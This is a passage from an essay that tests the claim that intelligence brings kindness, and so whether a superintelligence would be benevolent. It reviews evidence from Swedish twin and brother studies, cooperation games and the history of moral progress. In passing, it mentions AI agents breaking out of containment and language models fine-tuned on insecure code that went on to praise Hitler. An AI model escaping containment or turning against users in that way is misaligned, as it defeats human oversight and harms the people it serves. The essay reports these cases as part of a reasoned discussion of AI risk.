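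Erceg and colleagues point out that their result goes against most earlier research. It also seems to conflict with Swedish records on 1.2 million people. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) reports that, in those records, each extra standard deviation of intelligence is associated with a 40% higher likelihood of donating and a 31% higher likelihood of voting. The Swedish donation figure measures whether people give at all, whereas Erceg and colleagues asked how much they gave. A few very large donations can distort a correlation with amounts, and people may not remember what they gave. The Swedish records are therefore much better evidence on whether smarter people are more likely to donate.

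### The very intelligent

The argument that a superintelligence will be kind because smart people are kind should also be checked against the smartest people, but there is much less research on them. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* compares members of Mensa, a society for people whose test scores are in the top 2%, with the general population. Its review of earlier work names only two of the Big Five personality traits as reliably different in gifted people, and agreeableness isn't one of them. Gifted people are more open to experience, by around half a standard deviation, and less prone to anxiety and low moods.

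In *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson compared 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 to 756 others with an average of about 115. Both groups answered a questionnaire on 72 offences, from the trivial to the very serious. The higher-IQ group admitted to most of the offences at higher rates.

Oleson's results are hard to compare with the Finnish result, which they seem to contradict. He relied on self-reports, so he could count crimes that never reached a court, and his comparison group was itself well above average in intelligence. His very intelligent participants came largely from a society for people with exceptional scores. People who join such a society and then agree to fill in a long questionnaire about their crimes may not be typical of people with an IQ of 149. They may also have been franker than the comparison group, or prouder of what they had got away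 with. His results are a good reason not to assume that crime keeps falling as intelligence rises, but they're weak evidence that genius makes people criminal.

The Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg after the Second World War are a more famous group of intelligent wrongdoers. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 of them a German version of a standard IQ test and published the scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). The scores ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published a violently antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht. Hermann Göring scored 138. The average was 128, which is higher than about 97% of people score.

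There are several reasons to be cautious about these scores. The test adjusted for age, which raised the older men's results. Schacht, the highest scorer, was one of three defendants the court acquitted. Most importantly, these men had risen to the top of a large modern state, and people who do that tend to be clever whatever the state's aims. To learn whether intelligence had made them any better or worse, Gilbert would have needed scores from similar officials who refused to take part. His results do show that someone who helps to organise mass murder can have a high IQ, a good education and long experience of public life.

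### Wise people

Some people will feel that all this misses the point. They expected kindness from wise people, who are thoughtful and hard to provoke and whom others go to for advice, not from anyone with good test scores. The person who challenged the young Yudkowsky had the same idea.

Psychologists disagreed for a long time about what wisdom was. In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), Igor Grossmann and colleagues set out a "common model" that many researchers could accept. One part is a way of thinking about one's own thinking, which includes admitting the limits of one's knowledge, looking at a problem from several points of view and fitting the response to the situation. The other is a set of moral aspirations, such as balancing one's own interests against other people's, caring about the truth and feeling a common humanity with others.

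Some researchers measure wisdom by describing a difficult situation and asking people to think aloud about it. In one well-known example, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married immediately. People who say only that this is out of the question score lower than those who first consider whether she is seriously ill, has lost her parents or lives in a country with different customs. Other researchers ask people how they handled a recent quarrel, or use questionnaires. One widely used questionnaire counts compassion as a third of wisdom.

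Scores on these measures are only weakly related to scores on intelligence tests. There is some relation because keeping several points of view in mind takes some intelligence. But many people who are excellent at abstract puzzles are no better than average at imagining why a neighbour is angry with them.

If wisdom includes moral aspirations, then wise people are good by definition. People ordinarily use the word in much the same way, and few would call a brilliant swindler wise, however well he understood his victims. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues (2002) asked students to name famous people who were wise and others who were intelligent. Students often named Gandhi for wisdom and Einstein for intelligence, and the two lists barely overlapped.

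This makes wise people a misleading sample. Imagine a town of 10,000 people in which intelligence and kindness are unrelated. A tenth of the people are very intelligent, and a tenth of those, 100 people, are also very kind. If people there call only these 100 wise, then every wise person will be both intelligent and kind. It will look as though the two traits go together, because the other 900 intelligent people never come to mind as examples.

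Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires it to outperform humans in "general wisdom". If that includes concern for others, any superintelligence is likewise kind by definition. But an unkind machine that didn't meet the definition could still design weapons, win arguments and run companies better than any human.

### Rules, civic duties and care

Intelligence is most strongly linked to following rules, at least across the ordinary range of ability. It is also fairly clearly linked to civic acts such as voting and giving to charity. Its correlations with caring about other people are mostly close to zero, and the main exception depends on a single survey of teenagers.

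Care is the hardest of these to measure, so studies could well have missed a weak link with intelligence, though so many studies are much less likely to have missed a strong one. Still, someone could easily get the impression that clever people are kinder. If a person never steals, votes in every election and gives to the local hospice, almost all their neighbours will think they are kind. People like that are somewhat more intelligent than average, but their neighbours mostly have to guess whether they care about those around them any more than the rest of the street does.

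## Why do smarter people tend to behave better?

People with higher test scores commit fewer crimes and give to charity more often. This may be due to a common cause, a third factor that produces both traits. Good homes, for example, could produce children who are both clever and well behaved. Age is a common cause in most primary schools, where the taller children read better than the shorter ones because they are mostly older.

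The rival explanations are easier to compare as diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects. The last column shows what would happen under each explanation if a person's intelligence rose and nothing else about them changed.

| Explanation | Diagram | If only intelligence rose |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | intelligence ← good home → good conduct | Conduct would stay the same |
| Causal path | intelligence → foresight → good conduct | Conduct would improve |
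| Reverse cause | bad conduct → missed school → low test scores | Conduct would stay the same |
| Measurement | intelligence → evading the police → clean record | The record would improve, but not the conduct |

More than one of these explanations can be true. But intelligence itself is a reason to expect better conduct only if it causes better conduct, so it matters how much of the pattern remains after accounting for the other explanations.

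### Parents, genes and lead

In the 2023 working paper *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson list several possible common causes of intelligence and good behaviour. Intelligent children tend to have intelligent parents, who may also teach them to be generous. They also tend to grow up in better-off neighbourhoods, with less of the lead and air pollution that harm a child's developing brain. If lead makes children learn more slowly and hit each other more readily, intelligence will correlate with good behaviour even if neither affects the other.

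Some of these causes act early. *Pervasive influence of maternal and paternal criminal offending on early childhood development*, a study of 66,477 Australian children, found that five-year-olds with a parent who had broken the law were more likely to be behind in both thinking and behaviour. The link was strongest when the parent's crime was violent. But parents give their children both a home and genes, and either could explain the link.

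*Paternal Antisocial Behavior and Sons' Cognitive Ability* separates the effects of a father's crimes from those of his genes by comparing cousins, using records on 1,177,173 young Swedish men. Sons of men with a criminal conviction had lower test scores on average, but the gap between cousins shrank as their fathers shared more genes, and eventually disappeared. If the father's crimes had lowered the scores, perhaps by making home life chaotic, the gap should have remained even between the sons of identical twins, only one of whom had a conviction. Genes that make fathers more likely to be convicted seem to go with lower scores in their sons.

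Genes affect behaviour enough that they could be a common cause of intelligence and good conduct. They account for about half of the variation in antisocial behaviour, and the environment that siblings share accounts for about a fifth, according to *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage as independent predictors*. However, a gene might also improve conduct by raising intelligence, so finding that genes matter doesn't tell us whether they influence the two separately or intelligence itself improves conduct.

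### Twins with different scores

Elinder and Erixson tried to remove common causes by comparing twins. They started with the enlistment test scores of 1.2 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1979, over 90% of the men born each year. The men took the tests at 18 or 19 and had reason to try hard, because good scores led to more attractive postings.

Elinder and Erixson then looked up what the men did decades later. Tax records showed who had given at least 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. Electoral rolls showed who had taken part in the 2009 election to the European Parliament, in which fewer than half of Swedes voted. The vehicle register showed whose household had owned a car that could run on electricity, ethanol, biodiesel or natural gas.

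All three kinds of behaviour became more common with each step up the nine-point ability scale. Men in the top category were more than five times as likely to give to charity as men in the bottom category, and more than twice as likely as men with average scores. Scores for logical and verbal ability were the best predictors. Among about 3,000 women who had volunteered for service, giving and voting also rose with ability, but ability had no clear link with cars.

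The men included 5,890 pairs of twins. In about 70% of pairs the brothers had different scores, and in about 30% the gap was more than a standard deviation. For twin *i* in pair *j*, Elinder and Erixson's model is

*y*ᵢⱼ = α + β*C*ᵢⱼ + γ*P*ᵢⱼ + δⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where *y* is the behaviour, *C* is cognitive ability, *P* is an army psychologist's rating of the man's personality, δ is everything the twins have in common and ε is everything else. Subtracting one twin from the other gives

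*y*₁ⱼ − *y*₂ⱼ = β(*C*₁ⱼ − *C*₂ⱼ) + γ(*P*₁ⱼ − *P*₂ⱼ) + (ε₁ⱼ − ε₂ⱼ)

The term δ has dropped out, which removes the effects of the twins' parents, their neighbourhood, the lead in their water and usually their school. We can now check whether the twin with the higher score was also the one who gave or voted. The table compares the result with the raw link for all men, using the working paper's figures.

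| Increase in likelihood for one standard deviation more ability | Giving | Voting | Eco-friendly car |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 41% | 30% | 14% |
| Within twin pairs | 26% | 11% | 13% |
| Share of the link that survives | 63% | 37% | 93% |

The figure for cars overstates how much of the link remains within twin pairs. The raw link happened to be steeper among the twins than among other men (2.2 percentage points against 1.7), and only about 70% of that steeper link remains. The car result is also the least certain of the three. Elinder and Erixson (2025) published the final version of the study in The Economic Journal, with almost the same raw figures. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that the final version used 5,786 twin pairs and that the link with cars was no longer statistically significant within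 them. Family background explained about half of the original association.

Elinder and Erixson conclude that there is probably a direct link between intelligence and these behaviours. Comparing twins makes that much more plausible, but a few other explanations remain possible.

Comparing twins doesn't control for anything that happened to only one of them. A difficult birth, a head injury or a different set of friends could have affected both his score and his later conduct. Some genetic differences also remain, because the register identifies twins by their parents and date of birth, so the pairs include fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other brothers. The personality rating covers some of the remaining differences, such as persistence and willingness to take responsibility. It didn't predict any of the three behaviours once the model included ability and family,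 but it wasn't designed to measure kindness.

Comparing twin brothers also cancels out the influence of the society they share. Both grew up in Sweden, where schools, newspapers and neighbours treat voting as a duty and giving as admirable, and Elinder and Erixson chose these behaviours partly because people generally encourage them. The comparison can show that a more able man does more of what his society approves of, but not what he would have done in a society that approved of something else. If honour had required the brothers to avenge insults, the more able one might have learned that sooner too.

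### Brothers and violent crime

In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) compared 700,514 Swedish men's scores on the same enlistment tests with their convictions for violence, from threats and assault to homicide, between 1973 and 2009. Men with a conviction averaged 3.8 on the nine-point scale, against 5.2 for the rest, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

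Frisell and colleagues first adjusted for childhood household income, whether the mother was single, and town size, which made almost no difference. Many earlier researchers had stopped at about this point and concluded that low intelligence causes crime. Comparing brothers changed the result much more. The table shows coefficients from a statistical model of the risk of conviction. A more negative coefficient means that the risk falls faster as ability rises.

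| Pairs | Ordinary comparison | Between brothers | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers who grew up apart | −0.18 | −0.16 | 89% |
| Half-brothers who grew up together | −0.18 | −0.13 | 72% |
| Full brothers | −0.19 | −0.10 | 53% |

If a man has a 7% risk of conviction, which is close to the average, the ordinary comparison predicts a risk of about 3% for a man one standard deviation higher in cognitive ability. The comparison between full brothers predicts nearly 5%.

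Part of the drop is an illusion, because test scores contain some luck. A man who slept badly before the test gets a score that is too low, and his brother doesn't share the bad night. Taking the difference between brothers cancels much of their real ability, which they have in common, but none of the luck. If there were no common causes at all, the coefficient between brothers would be

(*b* / *r*) × (*r* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

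where *b* is the ordinary coefficient, *r* is the reliability of the test and *s* is the correlation between brothers' scores. Here *b* is −0.19 and *s* is 0.49. Frisell and colleagues think the reliability was between 0.8 and 0.9, which gives an expected coefficient of −0.14 to −0.17. The real one was −0.10. So common causes are at work, but they are less important than the raw drop suggests, and about 60 to 70% of the link survives.

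Frisell and colleagues suspect that the common causes include how parents bring up their children. Family income by itself seems unlikely to be one of them. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a Finnish study of more than 650,000 people, compared siblings and found no sign that growing up with a lower income caused arrests for violent crime.

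Comparing brothers removes a common cause of intelligence and behavior only if brothers are more alike in that cause than they are in intelligence. Full brothers share about half of the genes that vary between people, and the correlation between their scores is also about a half, so the comparison leaves most genetic common causes in place. For example, genes that make a man impulsive might both lower his score and get him into fights. The same problem applies to the fraternal twins in Elinder and Erixson's study. So although the table shows less of the link surviving when brothers have more in common, that pattern isn't enough to conclude that nothing would be left among identical twins.

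Comparing brothers doesn't solve the problem of clever offenders either, since the more intelligent brother may also be better at getting away with crime. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of their result. Less able offenders may be easier to identify and worse at lying and handling an interrogation. Donation records are less prone to this bias because they don't depend on anyone being caught.

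### From ability to conduct

Suppose, then, that about half of the pattern is causal. Intelligence could improve behavior in many ways. The psychologist Stewart-Williams suggests in *Smarter People Are More Prosocial* that smarter people may learn moral norms faster, reason better about morality, see other people's points of view more easily and better understand what everyone gains from cooperation. Giving may also be less of a sacrifice for them, because they can more easily earn the money back. And since they tend to have better careers, they have more to lose from a criminal conviction.

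The evidence doesn't support the idea that smarter people give more because they can more easily afford to. Smarter Swedes do earn more, but Erixson, quoted by Uppsala University, was surprised that this didn't explain their generosity.

Education has held up better as an explanation, though the evidence is confusing. In the working paper, adjusting for education, income, marriage and children hardly changed the results for twins, but according to Petrova, education explained part of the link in the published version. Schools might teach pupils to care about strangers, and able pupils stay in school longer. Yet when Sweden lengthened primary schooling in the 1950s and 1960s and put more emphasis on good citizenship, the pupils grew up no more likely to give to charity, donate blood or vote than those taught under the old system. Elinder (2019), in *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*,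 calls this result somewhat surprising. Perhaps university matters more than primary school, or the jobs and friends that come with a degree matter more than what schools teach.

Fear of losing a career may deter some adults from crime, but it can't be the whole explanation. Frisell and colleagues point out that low intelligence and bad behaviour already go together before children start school. This also counts against the reverse explanation, that badly behaved children miss lessons and so do worse on tests.

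The most direct evidence about the role of understanding other people comes from Guo and colleagues' survey of Chinese students, in which empathy and a wish to be moral could explain why more intelligent students helped others more. But a single survey can't establish which came first, and students who help others a lot may come to think of themselves as moral as a result.

Genetic studies offer another kind of evidence, because nothing a person does can change the genes they were conceived with. Researchers add up many tiny genetic differences into a score that weakly predicts how far someone will go in education or how well they will do on tests. *Learning to give* (2026) applied such scores to siblings in Wisconsin. People with a higher score for education were more likely to give blood, donate to charity and volunteer, although the score explained only about 2% of the differences between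 people. The score had no clear link with informal help, such as giving a neighbour a hand.

Graeber, Maneein and Schröder (2026), in *Genes, Cognitive Skills, and Preferences*, found something similar in Germany using a genetic score for cognitive skill. People with higher scores said they trusted others more and were slightly more likely to lend friends money or belongings, but the scores had no reliable link with altruism or helping. The genetic scores in both studies are crude, which makes small effects hard to detect. Parents who pass on the genes also provide the home, so the scores may partly reflect upbringing. Still, the results fit the raw findings, in which intelligence was more closely linked to civic behaviour than to care.

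Formal good deeds often involve some administration. Donors have to choose a charity, remember to pay and, in Sweden, give a personal identity number to get the tax reduction. Voters have to keep track of the date. Administration seems to have mattered a great deal in a case that Elinder and Erixson studied with other researchers. During the pandemic, Swedes with higher test scores got vaccinated against COVID-19 sooner, even within pairs of twins. Because vaccination also protects other people, this could easily have been read as a sign that smarter people were more considerate.

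In most of Sweden, however, people had to book their own appointments, while the authorities in Uppsala sent out pre-booked ones. Bäckström (2023), in *Difficult decisions led to unequal vaccination rates*, reports that 80% of a low-scoring group in Uppsala were vaccinated within 40 days, which was 140 days faster than in the country as a whole. According to Elinder's project report, the difference between people with high and low scores almost disappeared. Most low scorers had apparently been willing to get vaccinated, but having to book through a website had held them back.

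The case might be unusual, because vaccination also protects the person who has it, and no one has tried sending people a pre-filled donation form that they only need to confirm. But it shows that two groups with similar motives can behave very differently. Intelligence made the good deed easier to do, which wouldn't have helped someone who didn't want to do it.

### Games in which cooperation pays

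Foresight is the explanation with the best experimental evidence. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), the economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave students at the University of Warwick a test of abstract reasoning, then split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why. Two days later, the students played the Prisoner's Dilemma for real money against others in their own group.

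In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

Defecting against a cooperative partner therefore gains two points at first, but loses more overall if the partner responds by defecting from then on. Cooperating throughout earns 4 × 48 = 192 points on average. Defecting earns 50 in the first round and 25 in each of the other three, for a total of 125, which is 67 fewer than cooperating.

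Both groups began by cooperating about equally often. As the students played more games, the higher-scoring group rose to between 80 and 90%, while the lower-scoring group stayed at about 40%. Much of the gap came from a particular mistake. After a round in which both players had cooperated, students in the lower-scoring group were more likely to defect in the next one. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule and can even repeat it but fail to apply it at the right moment. (These were all university students, so "lower-scoring" is relative.)

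The higher-scoring students might still have been nicer people, so Proto and colleagues ran the experiment again with only a 50% chance of another round. This shorter game lasts two rounds on average, and cooperating with a cooperative partner earns 96 points against 75 for defecting, a gain of 21 instead of 67. A player who tries to cooperate with someone who always defects loses 13 points in either version. A player should therefore try to cooperate if the probability of a cooperative partner is above 13/(67 + 13), or 16%, in the longer game, and above 13/(21 + 13), or 38%, in the shorter one.

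If the smarter students had cooperated out of kindness, they should have kept cooperating more than the others in the shorter games. Except in one odd session, they didn't, and cooperation was low in both groups. Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people are "not unconditional cooperators". After the longer games, they also asked the students whether they had cooperated because it felt right or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups gave similar answers. If anything, the smarter students were quicker to punish a partner who defected.

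The two groups cooperated about equally well in another game, the Stag Hunt, where a player whose partner is cooperating gains nothing by defecting, even in the short run. Intelligence made a difference mainly when students had to give up a small gain now for a larger one later, a result also emphasized in the published version (2019). According to that version, agreeableness raised cooperation too, but only for a while. More agreeable students started out more cooperative, and then everyone adjusted to their partners' behavior.

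Less intelligent people benefited too. When Proto and colleagues mixed students with high and low intelligence scores, both groups cooperated more over time and ended up with similar earnings. The smarter students didn't exploit the others, possibly because teaching them to cooperate was more profitable. But none of the students knew their partners' scores.

In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues later told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation fell. The more intelligent players were less trusting when their partners were less able. In a game where the two players preferred different outcomes and the stakes were fairly even, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best.

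Intelligence predicts behavior less reliably in games that people play only once. Elinder and Erixson list nine earlier laboratory studies of intelligence and generosity or cooperation, many of which used such games. The more intelligent players were less generous in four studies, more generous in three and no different in two. We would expect roughly this if foresight explains much of smarter people's good behavior, since foresight gives players little reason to be generous when they won't meet again.

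### Feelings and incentives

Factors that affect both intelligence and conduct account for much of the link between them, perhaps a third of it for violent crime and more than half for voting. The other possible explanations mostly depend on something besides intelligence. Foresight improves people's conduct if they will meet the same people again. Learning norms quickly helps people who want to fit in, and being good with forms helps people who already want to donate. Understanding another person's point of view makes a sympathetic person more considerate, but it also helps a swindler. Nearly everyone in these studies had at least some sympathy for others, wanted some approval and lived under laws that could punish them, so the studies can't show how extra intelligence would affect someone with none of these.

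Intelligence may also supply some of the motive for helping others. Elinder and Erixson cite the philosopher Peter Singer, who suggested in 1981 that ethical reasoning may be a side effect of high intelligence, which evolved for other purposes. Such reasoning could make people care about strangers they would otherwise have ignored. In a separate survey of 581 of the Swedish men, those who were one standard deviation more able rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic, which is consistent with Singer's idea. But the survey had no twin comparison, and its terms did not allow Elinder and Erixson to check the answers against the men's donations. Tax records also can't show whether a man gives because he has thought hard about distant strangers or because everyone at his office does.

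## Has moral progress come from growing knowledge?

In 1800, slavery was legal in most of the world, and roughly one adult in eight could read. Today no country's law lets one person own another, and nearly nine in ten adults can read. Many people think civilisations became more humane because they learned more. History can test this idea, but only imperfectly, since many things changed at once. A comparison of Swedish brothers is no help here, because both grew up with the same society's ideas of right and wrong.

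### Aaronson's argument from education

Aaronson made the case in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in 2023, while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, and points to people with an IQ of 180 and wide learning who now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks that when great intelligence occurs without decent goals, something has usually separated the two.

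"Orthogonal" means at right angles, so Aaronson calls his own view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", though he doesn't say how large the angle is. The metaphor matches the way statisticians draw two traits as arrows, with the correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between them. A right angle gives a correlation of 0, 80 degrees gives 0.17, and 60 degrees gives 0.5.

Aaronson rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent in practice. If they were, he argues, education would help people get what they want without improving what they want, and we should hope that anyone who doesn't share our values stays ignorant. He can't accept this. He thinks education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their means, by widening their sympathies and leading to the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and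 individual rights. He grants that there are exceptions, and that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, had never learned how to build a bomb. He also says that a paperclip-maker could master all of moral philosophy without ever using it to question its goal, but that such a machine wouldn't come about easily.

Someone can believe that education improves people and still accept the practical thesis. A child who learns that stealing hurts the shopkeeper may stop, but only if the child already dislikes hurting people. If education works this way, it improves most people because of what they already care about, and it wouldn't change a paperclip-maker's goals. Aaronson's argument requires education to also give people concerns they didn't have before.

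His main historical evidence is the Second World War, which he calls a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis". The Nazis had professors, but he describes most as resentful second-raters and counts the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. The Allies had Einstein and other refugees, the codebreakers, and philosophers such as Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. In his view, the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the ablest people.

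The refugees had less choice than this suggests. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work on the atomic bomb, lost his university post in 1933 under a law against officials of Jewish descent. Enrico Fermi left Italy after its race laws threatened his wife. An equally cruel government would have kept its physicists if it had persecuted a group with fewer of them. Some of the Nazis' supporters were also able people. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who backed Hitler early, had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

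The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which inflicted most of Germany's military losses and had killed millions of its own citizens. And even if decent countries do attract clever people, it is their morality that brings the intelligence. The war would support Aaronson's claim only if cleverness had made the scientists decent, and we can't tell that from who fled where.

Aaronson has grown much more worried since. In 2023 he estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that he didn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". He thought that even readers who agreed with only a quarter of the book should want governments to be more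 cautious. In a comment below the post, he gave a human version of the orthogonality thesis, that having a PhD doesn't make anyone less likely to become a Nazi. He was sceptical of strong forms of the thesis but called it a huge question without an obvious answer.

Earlier that year, in *The Evil Vector*, Aaronson had welcomed some evidence that moral traits are linked in AI systems. Researchers had trained language models to write insecure computer code, and the models then also praised Hitler and urged users to kill themselves. Aaronson took this to mean that pushing a model towards good or bad behaviour in one area moves it the same way in others. But he didn't count it as evidence for moral realism, because the models had presumably just learned from human writing what people generally regard as good and evil.

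His later posts are more pessimistic. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, a talk to students at MIT, he said that his friends were probably right to be terrified of AI, and that superintelligences might treat humans as humans treated the dodo. He also described a very good future, but it depended on a superintelligence that shared human values. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. He changed his mind because AI was progressing so quickly and because he saw AI agents breaking out of containment. He hadn't learned anything new about education, so his argument from history has to be judged separately.

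### Singer's escalator and Pinker's test scores

Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) describes how reasoning could make people care about strangers. Evolution gave our ancestors some concern for their relatives and for people who might return a favour, and then they began to argue with each other.

Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on may end up somewhere they never meant to go. People who first learned to count sheep, for example, ended up discovering prime numbers. Moral reasoning can work the same way. A hunter who wants the largest share of the meat won't persuade anyone by saying "because it's me", so he has to give a reason that others could accept, such as that he tracked the animal. The same reason will favour someone else when they do the tracking. Once people are used to reasons that don't depend on who is speaking, one of them can ask why those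 reasons don't also apply to people outside the group.

This is a plausible account of how concern could spread without anyone's feelings changing first. But the hunter gives reasons because the others can refuse him the meat, and he might not bother to give any if he could take it. The account also depends on him minding his own inconsistency, and people tolerate much inconsistency when it suits them.

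The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) built on Singer's idea in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argues that violence has fallen over the centuries. He gives five main causes: trade, governments that punish violence, the growing influence of women, contact with other ways of life through travel and reading, and the escalator of reason. He doesn't think the escalator works automatically. Asked about it in Quillette's *There's nothing mystical about the idea that ideas change history* (2023), he agreed that the duty to value all lives equally has to work against people's natural preference for "kin, clan, and tribe".

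Pinker cites the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, as evidence that people have become better at reasoning. Scores rose by about three points a decade, so an average person of 1910 would score around 70 by recent standards. The gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning. Pinker suggests that this skill also helps people step outside their own point of view, and that its growth contributed to the campaigns for civil rights, women's rights and gay rights after the Second World War.

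The timing of the rise in test scores fits those campaigns, but not much else. Most of the fall in European murder rates happened before 1900, and Pinker credits it largely to stronger governments and trade. Scores were already rising between 1910 and 1945, when Europe fought the two deadliest wars in its history. More recently, scores have started to fall in some countries. *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) found a decline among Norwegian men born after about 1975, yet Norway hasn't become noticeably crueller. This is only a weak test, because the decline was small and laws and habits could keep a society decent for a long time after its reasoning slipped. But if scores mattered a great deal, we might expect some sign of it by now.

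In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker remains sceptical that AI will wipe out humanity. One of his reasons doesn't depend on AI being kind. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reposted, he argues that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with a will to power, two traits that merely came "bundled" in humans. That seems right, but sympathy came bundled with intelligence in humans too. If a machine can be intelligent without our ambition, it can also be intelligent without our concern for others.

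### Did violence really fall?

A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so several quiet decades may mean only that the next enormous war hasn't started yet. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb made this objection in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). They examined wars over the past 2,000 years, allowing for errors in the historical records, and found no trend in the gaps between the largest ones. They also calculated that the true average death toll of a war is considerably higher than the recorded average, because the worst possible wars are too rare to show up reliably in the records.

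A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose wars as deadly as the Second World War break out at random, once a century on average. The probability of having none for *t* years is then

*e*^(−*t*/100)

The probability that luck alone would produce such a long peace is 52% for the 66 years between 1945 and Pinker's book, and 44% for the 81 years up to 2026. The peace would have to last 300 years for that probability to fall below 5%, the usual standard for ruling out luck. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) used a more careful model and a different set of wars, and estimated that the peace would need to last another 100 to 140 years.

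Pinker had answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012). He said that his book discusses this feature of wars, and that it describes what has already happened and never claims that another terrible war is impossible. Much of the book is also about other kinds of violence, including murder, torture, slavery and the beating of children.

Cirillo and Taleb are right that the absence of a third world war is poor evidence that humanity has improved. But western Europe's murder rate fell from dozens per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one. Murders are numerous and mostly unconnected, so such a long fall is very unlikely to be a fluke. The end of legal slavery is also a real change. What caused these changes remains an open question.

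### Wealth, trade, governments and revolt

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018) argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that concern for outsiders is something like a luxury good. For most of human history, strangers could bring disease, raid the camp or compete for food, so it was useful to be suspicious of them. Buchanan and Powell think people still develop this suspicion when they live with scarcity and threats, and become more welcoming when life is safe and prosperous and institutions work. On this view, moral progress can reverse when these conditions worsen, even if people lose no knowledge.

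A change in knowledge can't explain the Nazis' rise in Germany between the wars. Germany was among the best-educated countries in the world in 1928, when the Nazis won 2.6% of the vote, and it was just as well educated in July 1932, when they won 37%. Between those elections, unemployment rose to around six million.

Growing knowledge may still have contributed a lot indirectly, because better medicine and farming help make people safe and prosperous. In that case, knowledge made it easier to be kind, which is different from making people want to be kind.

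Trade may also explain some moral progress, because it gives people a reason to keep foreigners alive and stay on good terms with them, but its effect depends on what people trade. Atlantic slavery was a trading business, and insurance and banking helped it grow. Governments reduced murder by punishing it and by giving people courts to settle their quarrels, but some also organised the largest killings in history.

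The people being mistreated also fought for change. Enslaved people in what is now Haiti rose up in 1791 and won independence in 1804. At Christmas 1831, as many as 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work and rebelled, and less than two years later Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire. It paid the owners £20 million and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that powerful people are bad at spotting the flaws in moral views that suit them. In her view, argument alone rarely corrects them, so the people they hold power over have to make the existing arrangement hard to maintain.

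Self-interest doesn't fully explain abolition. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. They give much of the credit to religious Dissenters who wanted to rid their own country of sin and whose political support governments needed. The Dissenters had strong moral beliefs, but those beliefs didn't come from any recent discovery.

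Facts did help to spread the campaign. In 1788, abolitionists published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, showing hundreds of people packed into its hold. A year later Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story. Many British readers had never had to think about what happened on the ships, and they were horrified to find out. Merchants had known about the conditions for decades and kept trading. The diagram worked on readers because they already believed it was wrong to treat people that way.

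### Those who can't fight back

When a group gains power while everyone around it gains knowledge, it is hard to tell which change led to the group's better treatment. It therefore helps to look at how advanced societies have treated those who could do little to resist them, because if knowledge improves goals by itself, the weak should benefit too.

Growing knowledge in Europe often did not bring better treatment for colonised peoples. In the early 1900s Germany was arguably the world's leading scientific country. Between 1904 and 1908, its troops in what is now Namibia killed most of the Herero people and about half of the Nama, driving many of them into the desert to die of thirst. Britain went on conquering other countries for decades after it abolished slavery. Some of what passed for knowledge made matters worse, because European scientists of the time supplied theories of race that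 made conquest look reasonable.

Most colonial rule has since ended. According to the United Nations, about 750 million people lived in dependent territories in 1945, almost a third of the world's population, and fewer than two million do now. Some people in the ruling countries had come to see empire as wrong. But the Second World War had also left those countries poor and exhausted, and independence movements had made the colonies expensive to hold. Although its citizens were among the best educated in the world, France fought for nearly eight years to keep Algeria.

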